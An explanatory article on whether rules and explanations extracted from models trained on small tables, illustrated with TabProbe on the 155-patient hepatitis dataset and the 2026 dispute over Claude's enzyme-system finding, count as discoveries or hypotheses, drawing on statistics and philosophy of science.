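# Are patterns extracted from a trained model discoveries or hypotheses? How to tell real patterns from spurious ones in small datasets

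## How patterns are extracted from a model trained on a small table

Pattern extraction means training a statistical model on a table of data and then reading regularities off the model. A regularity may be a rule ("patients with these two signs usually survive"), a ranking of features by importance, or the shape of an effect. Researchers often do this with very small tables, because a hundred rows may be all the data available on a rare disease. The pattern describes a model trained on only those rows, so it may not hold for patients in general. Its value as evidence depends on how the method produced it and exactly what the researcher claims.

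### Tables, models and chance

A table has one row per case and one column per feature. One much-used example covers 155 hepatitis patients. Gail Gong of Carnegie Mellon University donated it to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, in 1988. The archive's record, *Hepatitis* (1988), lists 19 features: age, sex, treatment with steroids or antivirals, symptoms such as fatigue, malaise (feeling generally unwell) and anorexia (loss of appetite), findings on the liver and spleen, and some laboratory measurements. Another column records whether the patient lived or died. The original documentation, *Hepatitis Domain* (1988), lists 32 deaths and 123 survivors, as does another archive's copy, OpenML's *hepatitis*. The base rate of survival, meaning the share of all patients who survived, is therefore 123/155, or 79.4%. According to OpenML, 75 of the 155 rows are missing at least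 one value.

A trained model is a function that takes the features of a row and returns a prediction, usually a probability for each outcome. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its predictions fit rows with known outcomes. A flexible model can fit those rows too closely, reproducing chance patterns in these 155 patients along with patterns that hold for hepatitis patients in general. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model less accurate on new patients than on the ones it was trained on. The usual check is to test on held-out data, meaning rows that were not used to train the model or choose the pattern. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the analyst splits the table into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set.

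Accuracy means little without the base rate beside it. Someone who predicts survival for every patient in the hepatitis table is right 79.4% of the time. The early results that *Hepatitis Domain* lists are 80% for Gong and 83% for a 1987 program named Assistant-86, so neither gained much on a predictor that ignores the patient altogether. (Accuracy does count both kinds of error alike, and a model that catches some of the deaths at the price of some false alarms may be more useful than the figure suggests.)

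Chance also produces differences, so even if a feature has nothing to do with survival, patients with it and patients without it will rarely survive at exactly the same rate. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the feature and survival are not associated in the population and that the difference between the groups is due to chance alone. A p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one in the table. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

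Finally, a real association can mislead because of a confounder, which is a variable that affects both the feature and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, patients on the drug may die more often than others even if the drug helps, because severe illness makes both the prescription and death more likely.

### What explanation methods return

Explanation methods take a trained model and report what its predictions rely on.

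SHAP values split a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Suppose a model's average prediction over the hepatitis patients is a 0.79 chance of survival, and its prediction for one patient is 0.60. The SHAP values of that patient's features add up to the difference of −0.19, perhaps −0.15 for a high bilirubin level, −0.07 for malaise and +0.03 for age. The method starts from the average prediction, adds the patient's feature values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. In practice it approximates this average, because the number of orders is enormous.

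Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a whole column. The analyst shuffles the column's values among the rows, which breaks its link with the outcome, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. If two columns carry much the same information, shuffling one may barely reduce accuracy because the model can still use the other. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the column is unrelated to the outcome.

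A partial dependence plot shows the shape of an effect. For each possible value $v$ of a feature, the method writes $v$ into that column in every row, leaves the other columns alone and averages the model's predictions:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, \text{other features of row } i)$$

Some of the rows this creates resemble no real patient. The ages in the hepatitis table run from 7 to 78, so the plot for age includes the model's prediction for a row that combines a seven-year-old's blood values with an age of 78.

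Rule extraction turns a model's behaviour into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". Of the four outputs, extracted rules are the easiest to mistake for discoveries, because they are worded as statements about patients, without reference to the model.

### Measuring a rule

Write $X$ for the conditions of a rule and $Y$ for its outcome. In a table of $n$ rows, let $n_X$ be the number of rows that meet the conditions, $n_Y$ the number that have the outcome and $n_{XY}$ the number with both. The four common measures are

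$$\text{support} = \frac{n_{XY}}{n} \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{n_{XY}}{n_X}$$

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{confidence}}{n_Y/n} \qquad \text{leverage} = \frac{n_{XY}}{n} - \frac{n_X}{n}\cdot\frac{n_Y}{n}$$

A rule's support is the share of rows in the table where both its conditions and its outcome hold. Its confidence is how often the outcome holds when the conditions do. Lift is confidence divided by the outcome's base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole table, so a lift of 1 means no association. Leverage is support minus the share of rows expected to have both the conditions and the outcome if the two were unrelated, so a leverage of 0 means no association.

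These formulas can be applied to two rules from the hepatitis table. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2026) gives them as its opening example: patients with antiviral treatment and malaise survive, and patients with malaise and anorexia survive. The paper gives no counts for the individual rules, but the matching patients can be counted in Rasool's *Hepatitis Data Set*, a mirror of the 155 raw rows. The figures below take code 2 in the raw data to mean "yes", as the sample rows in the 2026 paper appear to do. OpenML labels these codes the other way round, which would change malaise and anorexia in the rules to no malaise and no anorexia.

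| Conditions (outcome: survives) | Patients | Survivors | Support | Confidence | Lift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral and malaise | 78 | 69 | 44.5% | 88.5% | 1.11 | 0.046 |
| Malaise and anorexia | 92 | 84 | 54.2% | 91.3% | 1.15 | 0.071 |
| Malaise alone | 93 | 84 | 54.2% | 90.3% | 1.14 | 0.066 |
| None | 155 | 123 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 1.00 | 0 |

If the 92 patients with malaise and anorexia had survived at the base rate of 79.4%, 73 of them would have lived. In fact 84 did. Leverage is those 11 extra survivors divided by all 155 patients, or 0.071. At this base rate, even a rule with no exceptions could only reach a lift of 1/0.794, or 1.26.

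The row for malaise alone shows that malaise accounts for nearly all of the predictive power of both published rules, although each is stated as a combination of two conditions. Adding anorexia as a condition removes exactly one patient, who died, and adding antiviral treatment makes the rule slightly worse.

### How TabProbe queries a foundation model

Karabulut and colleagues used a method they call TabProbe to extract the rules from a tabular foundation model, which is a model already trained on a very large number of other tables. The best known is TabPFN. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables, according to *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2025). A program generated those tables from structural causal models, which are systems of equations in which some variables determine others.

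A tabular foundation model fits a new table "in a single forward pass without a training run" (Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues, 2026, *The Current Generation of Tabular Foundation Models*). It takes in the rows as context, much as a language model takes in a prompt, and its weights don't change. This approach is attractive for small tables because the model supplements the few rows with expectations learned from other data. Aerial+, an earlier rule miner introduced in *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, 2025), has to train a neural network on the table itself. The same group later argued that, with few rows, such a network may yield rules that miss the true associations.

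TabProbe works in four steps.

1. Choose one or two features and a value for each, say malaise = yes and anorexia = yes. Build a probe, an artificial row in which the chosen values have probability 1 and every other feature is spread evenly over its possible values.
2. Remove one column from both the table and the probe. Give the model the rest of the table as context, with the removed column as the thing to predict, and ask for the probability of each value of that column in the probe. Do this for every column in turn.
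3. Check the conditions. When the malaise column is the missing one, the model must give malaise = yes a probability of at least 0.5, and the same goes for anorexia. This is the condition threshold, and its purpose is to discard combinations that the model finds implausible.
4. Accept outcomes. Any other value in the table to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.8, the outcome threshold, becomes the outcome of a rule with these conditions.

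Karabulut and colleagues illustrate the steps with invented numbers and a condition threshold of 0.6. The model gives the conditions "antiviral and malaise" a score of 0.81, so they pass. It then gives survival 0.92 and death 0.08, so the method records a rule linking those conditions to survival. Any column can be the outcome, not just survival, so many rules from the hepatitis table will link one symptom or measurement to another.

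Besides serving its stated purpose, the condition threshold probably also filters out rare values. When a probe marks a single value, the model has to predict that value with its column missing and everything else spread evenly, so its prediction should be close to the value's frequency in the table. In the hepatitis table, the rarer value of ascites (fluid in the abdomen) has the strongest link with death. OpenML counts 20 patients with that value, of whom 14 died. A probe for that value alone would very probably fall short of 0.5, so no rule about those patients would appear. Consistent with this, Karabulut and colleagues found that raising the threshold left fewer rules with higher support, much as a minimum support does in older methods.

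### What the rules scored

Karabulut and colleagues ran TabProbe on five small medical tables of 72 to 155 rows. With TabPFN version 2.5, it returned an average of 286 rules per table, with a mean confidence of 86.3%. The number of rules ranged from about 14 on a cervical cancer table to about 718 on a table of autism screening in adolescents. On the hepatitis table, it returned an average of 604.6 rules over ten runs with different random seeds, with a mean confidence of 82.6%. They compared these results with FP-Growth, a standard algorithm that enumerates every combination of values above a minimum support. At a minimum support of 10%, FP-Growth found more rules, 1,462 per table, and they were somewhat more reliable on the tables' own rows, with a mean confidence of 91.7%.

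Those rows were also the rows that the model had received as context. All of these measures come from the full tables, with nothing held out, so they describe how well the rules fit the data that produced them. (One formula in the paper, for confidence, divides by the support of the outcome. This looks like a slip, since the definition in words and the group's 2025 paper both divide by the support of the conditions.)

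The preprint, including its appendix, contains no significance test of any rule. The appendix describes the foundation models' rules as "of higher statistical significance", but the phrase refers to two descriptive scores, interestingness and Zhang's metric. Zhang's metric compares a rule's confidence with the rate of the outcome among rows that don't meet the rule's conditions, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Neither score depends on the number of rows, so multiplying every count in a table by ten would leave both unchanged, even though the evidence that a rule isn't due to chance would be much stronger.

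Karabulut and colleagues suspected that FP-Growth and Aerial+ reach their higher confidence by overfitting. To test this, they mined rules on four fifths of each table, used two standard programs to build classifiers from the rules, and scored the classifiers on the remaining fifth. On the small tables, classifiers built from TabPFN's rules were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for FP-Growth at 10% support and 80.7% for Aerial+. This is fair evidence that the rules together carry information about new rows from the same table, but much weaker evidence for any single rule. The classifiers chose from hundreds of rules, mined with a looser condition threshold than the one used for the 286 rules, and a classifier can do well even if many of the rules available to it are worthless.

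### An 80% threshold beside a 79% base rate

An outcome threshold of 0.8 is less demanding than it sounds in the hepatitis table, where it is only 0.6 percentage points above the base rate of survival. If one more patient had lived, the statement "everyone survives" would have had a confidence of 124/155, or exactly 80%, and would have met the threshold with no conditions.

A small difference between groups is enough to close such a gap. A feature with two values splits the patients into two groups, and the overall survival rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so at least one group's rate must equal or exceed the average. In OpenML's counts, each of the table's 13 two-valued features has at least one value for which 80% or more of the patients survived. For the feature that records an enlarged liver, 96 of 120 patients with an enlarged liver lived (80%), and so did 22 of 25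 without one (88%). By this standard, an analyst could report both that patients with an enlarged liver survive and that patients without one survive. TabProbe applies its threshold to the model's probabilities, not to these raw shares, but a model that had learned only the base rate would already output 0.79 for every probe.

A rule that predicts death can almost never meet the same 80% threshold, because the overall death rate is only 20.6%. No single value of a two-valued feature identifies a group with a death rate that high. The highest is 70%, among the 20 patients with the rarer ascites value. A uniform threshold therefore fills the list with rules about the common outcome and leaves out the patients a doctor would most want to know about.

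Mean confidence has the same weakness. Karabulut and colleagues say that the foundation models' average of about 85% still indicates "significant patterns in the data", but this does not follow without the base rates. In their own results, higher confidence did not always come with stronger association. TabPFN's rules for a fertility table had a mean confidence of 87.9% but a mean Zhang's metric of only 0.08. Its rules for a table about acute inflammations had a lower mean confidence, 81.2%, but a much higher mean Zhang's metric, 0.61. For the hepatitis rules, the mean Zhang's metric was 0.16.

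### Claims about the model, the population and causes

"Patients with malaise and anorexia survive" can express three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

As a claim about the model, the rule means that TabPFN returns a probability of at least 0.8 for survival when given the hepatitis table and a probe with those two values marked. Running the query shows whether this is true. SHAP values, permutation importance and partial dependence plots are also claims about the model, even though they look like statements about patients. An extracted rule describes what the model returns, which may not resemble how the model gets there. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* compares six tabular foundation models and finds that some with similar accuracy generalise differently, some relying more on abstract rules and others on similarity to the examples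 in the table.

As a claim about the population, the pattern means that patients with malaise and anorexia survive more often than the rest of the population from which these 155 patients came. The 84 survivors out of 92 are evidence for this. The model's probability is at best indirect evidence, since it draws on the same 92 patients plus whatever TabPFN learned from synthetic tables unrelated to hepatitis. The population is also hard to identify, because the documentation gives the source of the data as "unknown" and refers readers to Gong.

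Read as a causal claim, a pattern means that changing the feature changes the outcome. Hardly anyone would read the malaise rule that way. The table doesn't show that antivirals help either, although the other published rule, "antiviral and malaise, therefore survives", is easier to read as causal because doctors can decide to give the treatment. On the same reading of the codes, 101 of the 131 treated patients lived (77%), compared with 22 of the 24 untreated ones (92%), and the rule passes the threshold only because it includes malaise. These figures don't establish that antivirals did harm, since the doctors may have treated the sicker patients. TabPFN's training on tables from causal models doesn't resolve this, because TabProbe estimates how probable survival is among patients who have a given feature, not the effect of giving a patient that feature.

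## The arguments over whether an extracted pattern is a discovery or a hypothesis

Some of the disagreement over extracted patterns arises because people use "discovery" both for coming up with an idea and for showing that it is right. The rest is about evidence. People disagree about whether a model that predicts well, together with an accurate account of how it predicts, justifies a claim about the world. They also disagree about whether data can support a rule that someone built to fit them.

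### Finding an idea and justifying it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the two senses in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), calling them the context of discovery and the context of justification. He left the question of how scientists arrive at a hypothesis to psychology and assigned philosophy the question of whether the evidence supports it. Karl Popper had taken a similar position in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). Despite the title, he held that there was a logic for testing ideas but no logical method for having new ones. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, which chemists accepted because it explained facts about benzene, such as how many distinct compounds they could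 make by replacing its hydrogen atoms.

Critics thought this gave too little credit to the way scientists find hypotheses. Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), argued that scientists often have good reasons for proposing a hypothesis before anyone has tested it. Kepler, for example, reasoned his way to the elliptical orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), found the distinction hard to apply to the way scientists actually gain and accept knowledge. Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), described a stage between the two, the context of pursuit, in which scientists decide which ideas are worth working on.

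Most extracted rules are probably best described as candidates for pursuit. In the hepatitis table, 84 of the 92 patients with malaise and anorexia survived, which is a better reason to look further than a daydream like Kekulé's. But his daydream used no data, so every known fact about benzene was still available to test the ring structure it suggested. TabProbe used all 155 patients to extract the hepatitis rule, which left none in the table to test it.

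The gap between finding a pattern and justifying it also matters more when checking is slow and expensive. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics and program search takes almost no effort. A system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A rule miner can produce hundreds of medical rules in an afternoon, but testing one of them on new patients may take years.

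### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A public argument in the autumn of 2026 arose from the same ambiguity. On 23 September Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced that "Claude autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and it occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that modern gene editing depends on.

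*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for human review. One agent, reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, reported seeing a repeat pattern "by eye". Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the repeat array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does.

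Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (the Japanese edition of "When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?") describes a widely shared post by one biologist, which the chair and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. The post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

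There was also a dispute over priority. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, quotes a University of Copenhagen specialist who said that he and his colleagues had told Claude about their research, and that the new finding matched it. *Media Monitor* (2026) names him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre and adds that Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations. By October, a headline described the discovery as "Claude-led", in quotation marks (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

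None of the critics disputes that the repeats exist. An array holds between 3 and 21 copies of a short repeat, and anyone with the sequences can count them. The critics deny that noticing the repeats amounts to a discovery, or that Claude noticed them first. All sides agree that the system's biological function is still a hypothesis. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, allows for this in its wording, concluding that language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

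The evidence for the hepatitis rule is weaker than the evidence for the enzyme system. Anyone can count the 84 survivors too, but the count covers only those 92 patients, so it is uncertain whether the pattern exists in the wider population, as well as what would explain it.

### Why a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough

Suppose the model were much better than anything trained on 155 patients, and the explanation of it were accurate. Many scientists who use explanation methods would then take the explanation as insight into the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when both are perfect. (A post-hoc explanation is one that an analyst produces after training, for a model too complicated to read directly.)

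Their argument runs as follows.

1. A phenomenon $f$ turns conditions into outcomes. A model $h$ approximates $f$, and an explanation $g$ approximates $h$.
2. Reliability compares the predictions of $h$ with the outcomes of $f$. A high score justifies using the model's predictions as evidence about outcomes.
3. Faithfulness compares $g$ with $h$. A high score means that $g$ correctly describes what the model computes.
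4. Neither comparison looks at how $f$ produces its outcomes. Two models could therefore score equally well on both, although one works as the phenomenon works and the other doesn't.
5. Scores that would be just as high if a claim about the phenomenon's structure were false cannot justify that claim. By "structure" Oh and Jin mean causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, where "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened under different conditions.

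The most concrete case for treating an extracted pattern as a hypothesis comes from a study of chest radiographs by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). Neural networks learned to detect a viral respiratory infection and did well on held-out images, but they lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Explanation methods correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell left from right on a radiograph. These markers helped predict the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations did not distinguish a marker from a diseased patch of lung. Telling them apart required knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

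New hospitals exposed the markers because the coincidence did not hold there. Oh and Jin next suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on signs of disease will then make identical predictions on all the available data, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but the assumption rules out finding such a patient. Researchers would have to create the case by altering an image or by finding a ward where everyone lies in the same position, and they need to know something about the phenomenon to do either.

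Even a model with no spurious features and no errors doesn't settle whether a pattern extracted from it is a discovery or a hypothesis. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up answers in a table. Their outputs agree for every input in the table, so the outputs can't show which method a third multiplying device uses. Similarly, if a scientist's model happens to match the phenomenon's inner workings, her belief about them is true only by luck, because she would have had the same evidence with a model that produced the same outputs another way.

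One reply is to build causal assumptions into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right form. A faithful explanation of the model might then describe the phenomenon correctly. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the explanation would be correct because of the assumptions, which the modeller supplied rather than extracted from the trained model.

#### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

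Oh and Jin's conclusion still allows explanations to supply candidate hypotheses, and they use the established distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations to define the limits of that role. A how-possibly explanation describes a way the phenomenon could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the way it does. For example, the hepatitis patients who received antivirals had a lower survival rate. The drugs may have harmed them, or doctors may have treated the sicker patients. Both are how-possibly explanations that fit the survival counts. A how-actually explanation would have to establish which of them happened, or that something else did.

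Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model with a faithful explanation can't establish a how-actually claim on its own, and doesn't automatically yield a how-possibly claim worth taking seriously. The left-right marker was useless as a hypothesis about the disease, even though a fairly reliable model did rely on it. To become a serious candidate, a pattern has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or at least be testable.

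One fair objection is that few careful scientists reason from the model alone. Oh and Jin acknowledge that a scientist with a faithful explanation would still consult the literature and run further experiments before publishing a mechanism. Their argument still rules out the hope that better explanation methods will eventually make this outside evidence unnecessary.

But the argument covers only structure, and Oh and Jin expressly exclude "merely predictive regularities" from that term. This limit matters more for small tables. "Patients with malaise survive more often than other patients" is a predictive regularity, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also assumes a reliable model, which is doubtful for the early hepatitis models, since they barely beat the base rate.

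### What an opaque model can contribute to understanding

Emily Sullivan's "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) is the best-known defence of the view that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they can't follow. She argues that the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves end up in sharply divided neighbourhoods. Understanding real segregation through this model depends on evidence about how people choose where to live, and hardly at all on how a programmer implements the model.

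She applies the same test to neural networks. A good deal of medical knowledge links the appearance of a skin lesion to cancer, and this supports a network that classifies lesions. Another network was supposed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, but the biological theory its developers connected with it had no comparable support. The two networks are about equally opaque, so opacity can't be the difference between them.

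Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept this only for a weak sense of understanding. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, agree with them and use AlphaFold2 as their example. This network predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, a problem that had been open for half a century, and a great deal of good evidence supports it. It has helped scientists understand the range of protein shapes better, but its predictions don't explain why proteins fold as they do, since they don't supply a mechanism. Evidently, a model's predictions can lack explanations even when more evidence links the model to the world.

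Boge and Mosig still think that explanation methods can help scientists understand phenomena, if the resulting explanations are testable. Their example of scurvy shows why it is useful to know a mechanism. James Lind's eighteenth-century trial showed that lemons worked against the disease. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain these failures until vitamin C was identified in the 1930s. The example also counts against setting the bar for "discovery" too high, because Lind established a valuable causal fact when nobody knew the mechanism.

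Juan Durán offers a different defence of opaque models based on reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises Durán's signs of reliability, which include sound design and maintenance of the algorithm, its use of established scientific theory, expert assessment, and acceptance by the scientific community. Oh and Jin agree with Durán about predictions and disagree only about mechanisms.

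Reliabilism justifies less trust in extracted rules than it may seem to. A good record of predictions would justify trusting the model's next prediction, but a rule extracted from the model is a different product and needs its own record. The relevant record is the share of all rules TabProbe has extracted from tables this small that held up among new patients. Its developers tested classifiers built from hundreds of rules, which doesn't measure that share.

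Oh's 2024 paper is more favourable to explanation methods than the later one with Jin, although it cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that common methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when an analyst uses them to infer how a model behaves. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can still contribute to scientific knowledge if scientists acknowledge its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance, since Oh's 2024 paper considers whether explanations can contribute to knowledge alongside such tests, while the later paper considers whether they suffice on their own.

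### When an explanation estimates a property of the population

A more technical argument for learning about the world from a model applies directly to claims about a population. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) start from the best possible predictor, the one with the smallest expected error. Statistical theory determines what this predictor returns. If training penalises squared error, for instance, it returns the average outcome among all cases with the given features. An explanation method that correctly summarises this predictor therefore summarises the population too. A real model only approximates the best predictor, so applying the same method to it gives an estimate of that summary.

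They set out five steps, using the example of a fictional researcher who wants to know how pupils' grades in Portuguese and mathematics are related.

1. State the question as a property of the population. Laura wants the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it. Her model also uses the pupils' other attributes, so she needs to know how those are distributed among pupils with each Portuguese grade.
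3. Choose an explanation method that makes the right calculation. Here it has to average the model's predictions over pupils who really have the grade in question.
4. Estimate the result from the rows available.
5. Work out the uncertainty, both from having few rows and from having an imperfect model.

The method that Laura needs is the conditional partial dependence plot. Unlike the ordinary version, it averages only over cases that really have the value $v$. If $m$ is the best possible predictor under squared error, then

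$$\mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X_j = v\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_j = v\,]$$

where $X$ stands for all the features, $X_j$ for the feature of interest and $Y$ for the outcome. The left side describes the model and the right side describes the population. With survival as 1 and death as 0, the right side is the survival rate among patients with the value $v$.

Laura's neural network had a squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on Portuguese grades alone. The plot was fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there were few pupils, so the true average could have been far from the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than the averaging. The intervals also assume that the training procedure would arrive at the best possible predictor on average over many samples, an assumption Freiesleben and colleagues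 call strong and untestable. The method reveals only associations, so it can't show what would happen to a pupil's mathematics grade if her Portuguese improved.

TabProbe doesn't pass the third step for the hepatitis rules. Its probe spreads the other features evenly across their possible values, but those values aren't equally common among real patients with malaise and anorexia. Even a perfect model's output might therefore differ from the survival rate among these patients.

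For a rule with two conditions, counting gives a better estimate of the survival rate than a model does. A model becomes useful when the conditions are so specific that very few rows meet them. Here, 84 of 92 patients survived, which gives an estimated survival rate of 91.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The interval lies above the base rate of 79.4%, but it is valid only for a rule chosen before anyone looked at the patient data, and this rule was chosen afterwards.

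### Models as generators of hypotheses

Several writers accept that an extracted pattern is a hypothesis and think it is useful enough as one. In "Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (2022), Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen argue that explanation methods help scientists explore. Scientists can use them to describe a phenomenon more precisely, find places to look for causal relationships and generate possible explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Zednik and Boelsen are vague about how the model connects to the phenomenon. That objection is weaker when a pattern is offered only as a starting point for research than when it is offered as something already learned.

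The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan turned the idea into a procedure in "Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation" (2024). They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges would jail before trial. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions using only the defendant's mugshot. To find out what it relied on, they generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the difference. People mentioned, among other things, how well-groomed and how heavy the faces looked. Other people then rated real mugshots for these qualities so the researchers could compare the ratings with the judges' decisions.

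This is persuasive because the hypothesis, "judges treat well-groomed defendants differently", is a statement about judges that someone can test without the algorithm. A rule such as "malaise and anorexia, therefore survives" is already a statement about patients that can be tested in the same way, which is a point in favour of rules over SHAP values.

But a generator of hypotheses is only as good as the share of its hypotheses that turn out to be true, and explanation methods can give opposite results. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to explain why a model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. SHAP indicated that her age raised the probability, while the paper's own method, also called Rule of Thumb, indicated that her age lowered it. The results differ because the methods answer different questions. By the paper's description,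 SHAP measures how the prediction changes when age moves from its mean to 30, while Rule of Thumb measures how much learning that a patient is 30 should change one's guess about the prediction. A researcher who read either result as showing that being 30 raises or lowers the risk of diabetes would have a hypothesis that depended on which method she used.

### Does it matter that the rule was built to fit the data?

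Philosophers distinguish between predicting an observation and accommodating it, which means building a hypothesis to fit an observation already made. The malaise rule accommodates the hepatitis table. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether fitting a rule to data in this way weakens the data's support for the rule.

John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence for it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, evidence supports a hypothesis because of the logical relation between them, which doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis. The survival of 84 of 92 patients would therefore support the rule equally well whether a doctor wrote it down in advance or TabProbe extracted it forty years later.

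Patrick Maher (1988) gave an example in which it matters whether results were predicted in advance or recorded afterwards. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and forecasts the hundredth. Another correctly forecasts the first 99 tosses before they happen and then forecasts the hundredth. Both now have 99 correct results and one forecast, and their lists may even be identical. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's final forecast more, because 99 successes suggest a reliable forecasting method. The timing therefore matters, but only indirectly, as evidence about the method.

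In "Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of the data. If Penny had overfitted the first part, her theory would probably have failed on the rest, so its success is evidence that she didn't. Annie's theory also fits the data well, but that isn't evidence against overfitting, because an overfitted theory fits the data it was built from very well.

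The advantage disappears if we know that Annie took precautions. One precaution is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which in its simplest form scores a model as

$$\log L - k$$

Here $L$ is the probability the fitted model gives to the data, and $k$ is the number of parameters the analyst adjusted to fit them. A higher score is better. The score subtracts $k$ because even a useless parameter improves the fit. On average, such a parameter raises $\log L$ by about half a unit on the data in hand and lowers it by about half a unit on new data of the same size, so the fit looks about one unit per parameter better than it would on new data.

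The hepatitis table records liver size for 145 patients, of whom 118 survived. A model with a single survival rate has a $\log L$ of −69.70. Using separate rates, 80% for patients with an enlarged liver and 88% for the others, raises it to −69.22. This gain of 0.48 is less than the 1 needed to justify an additional parameter under AIC, so the single rate is the better model by that criterion, even though both groups meet an 80% threshold for a rule. Separate rates for patients with and without antivirals raise $\log L$ by 1.56, which is just enough to justify the additional parameter.

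If Annie is careful in this way, her theory may well be the better one, because she used more data than Penny, and that matters a lot with 155 patients. But AIC counts only the parameters in the model being scored, not the features Annie tried and dropped. A feature unrelated to survival has about a 16% chance of gaining more than one unit of log-likelihood, and after five such features the odds are better than even that at least one will. So a reader has to know how the analyst searched in order to trust an accommodated rule on Hitchcock and Sober's terms.

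Deborah Mayo argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it were false. Using the same data to construct and support a claim is sometimes harmless by this standard. A teacher who averages her students' test scores builds her claim about the class average entirely from the data, but the test is as severe as it could be because the procedure would not have produced that average if it were wrong. However, a procedure that would have found some impressive pattern in any table does not severely test the pattern it finds.

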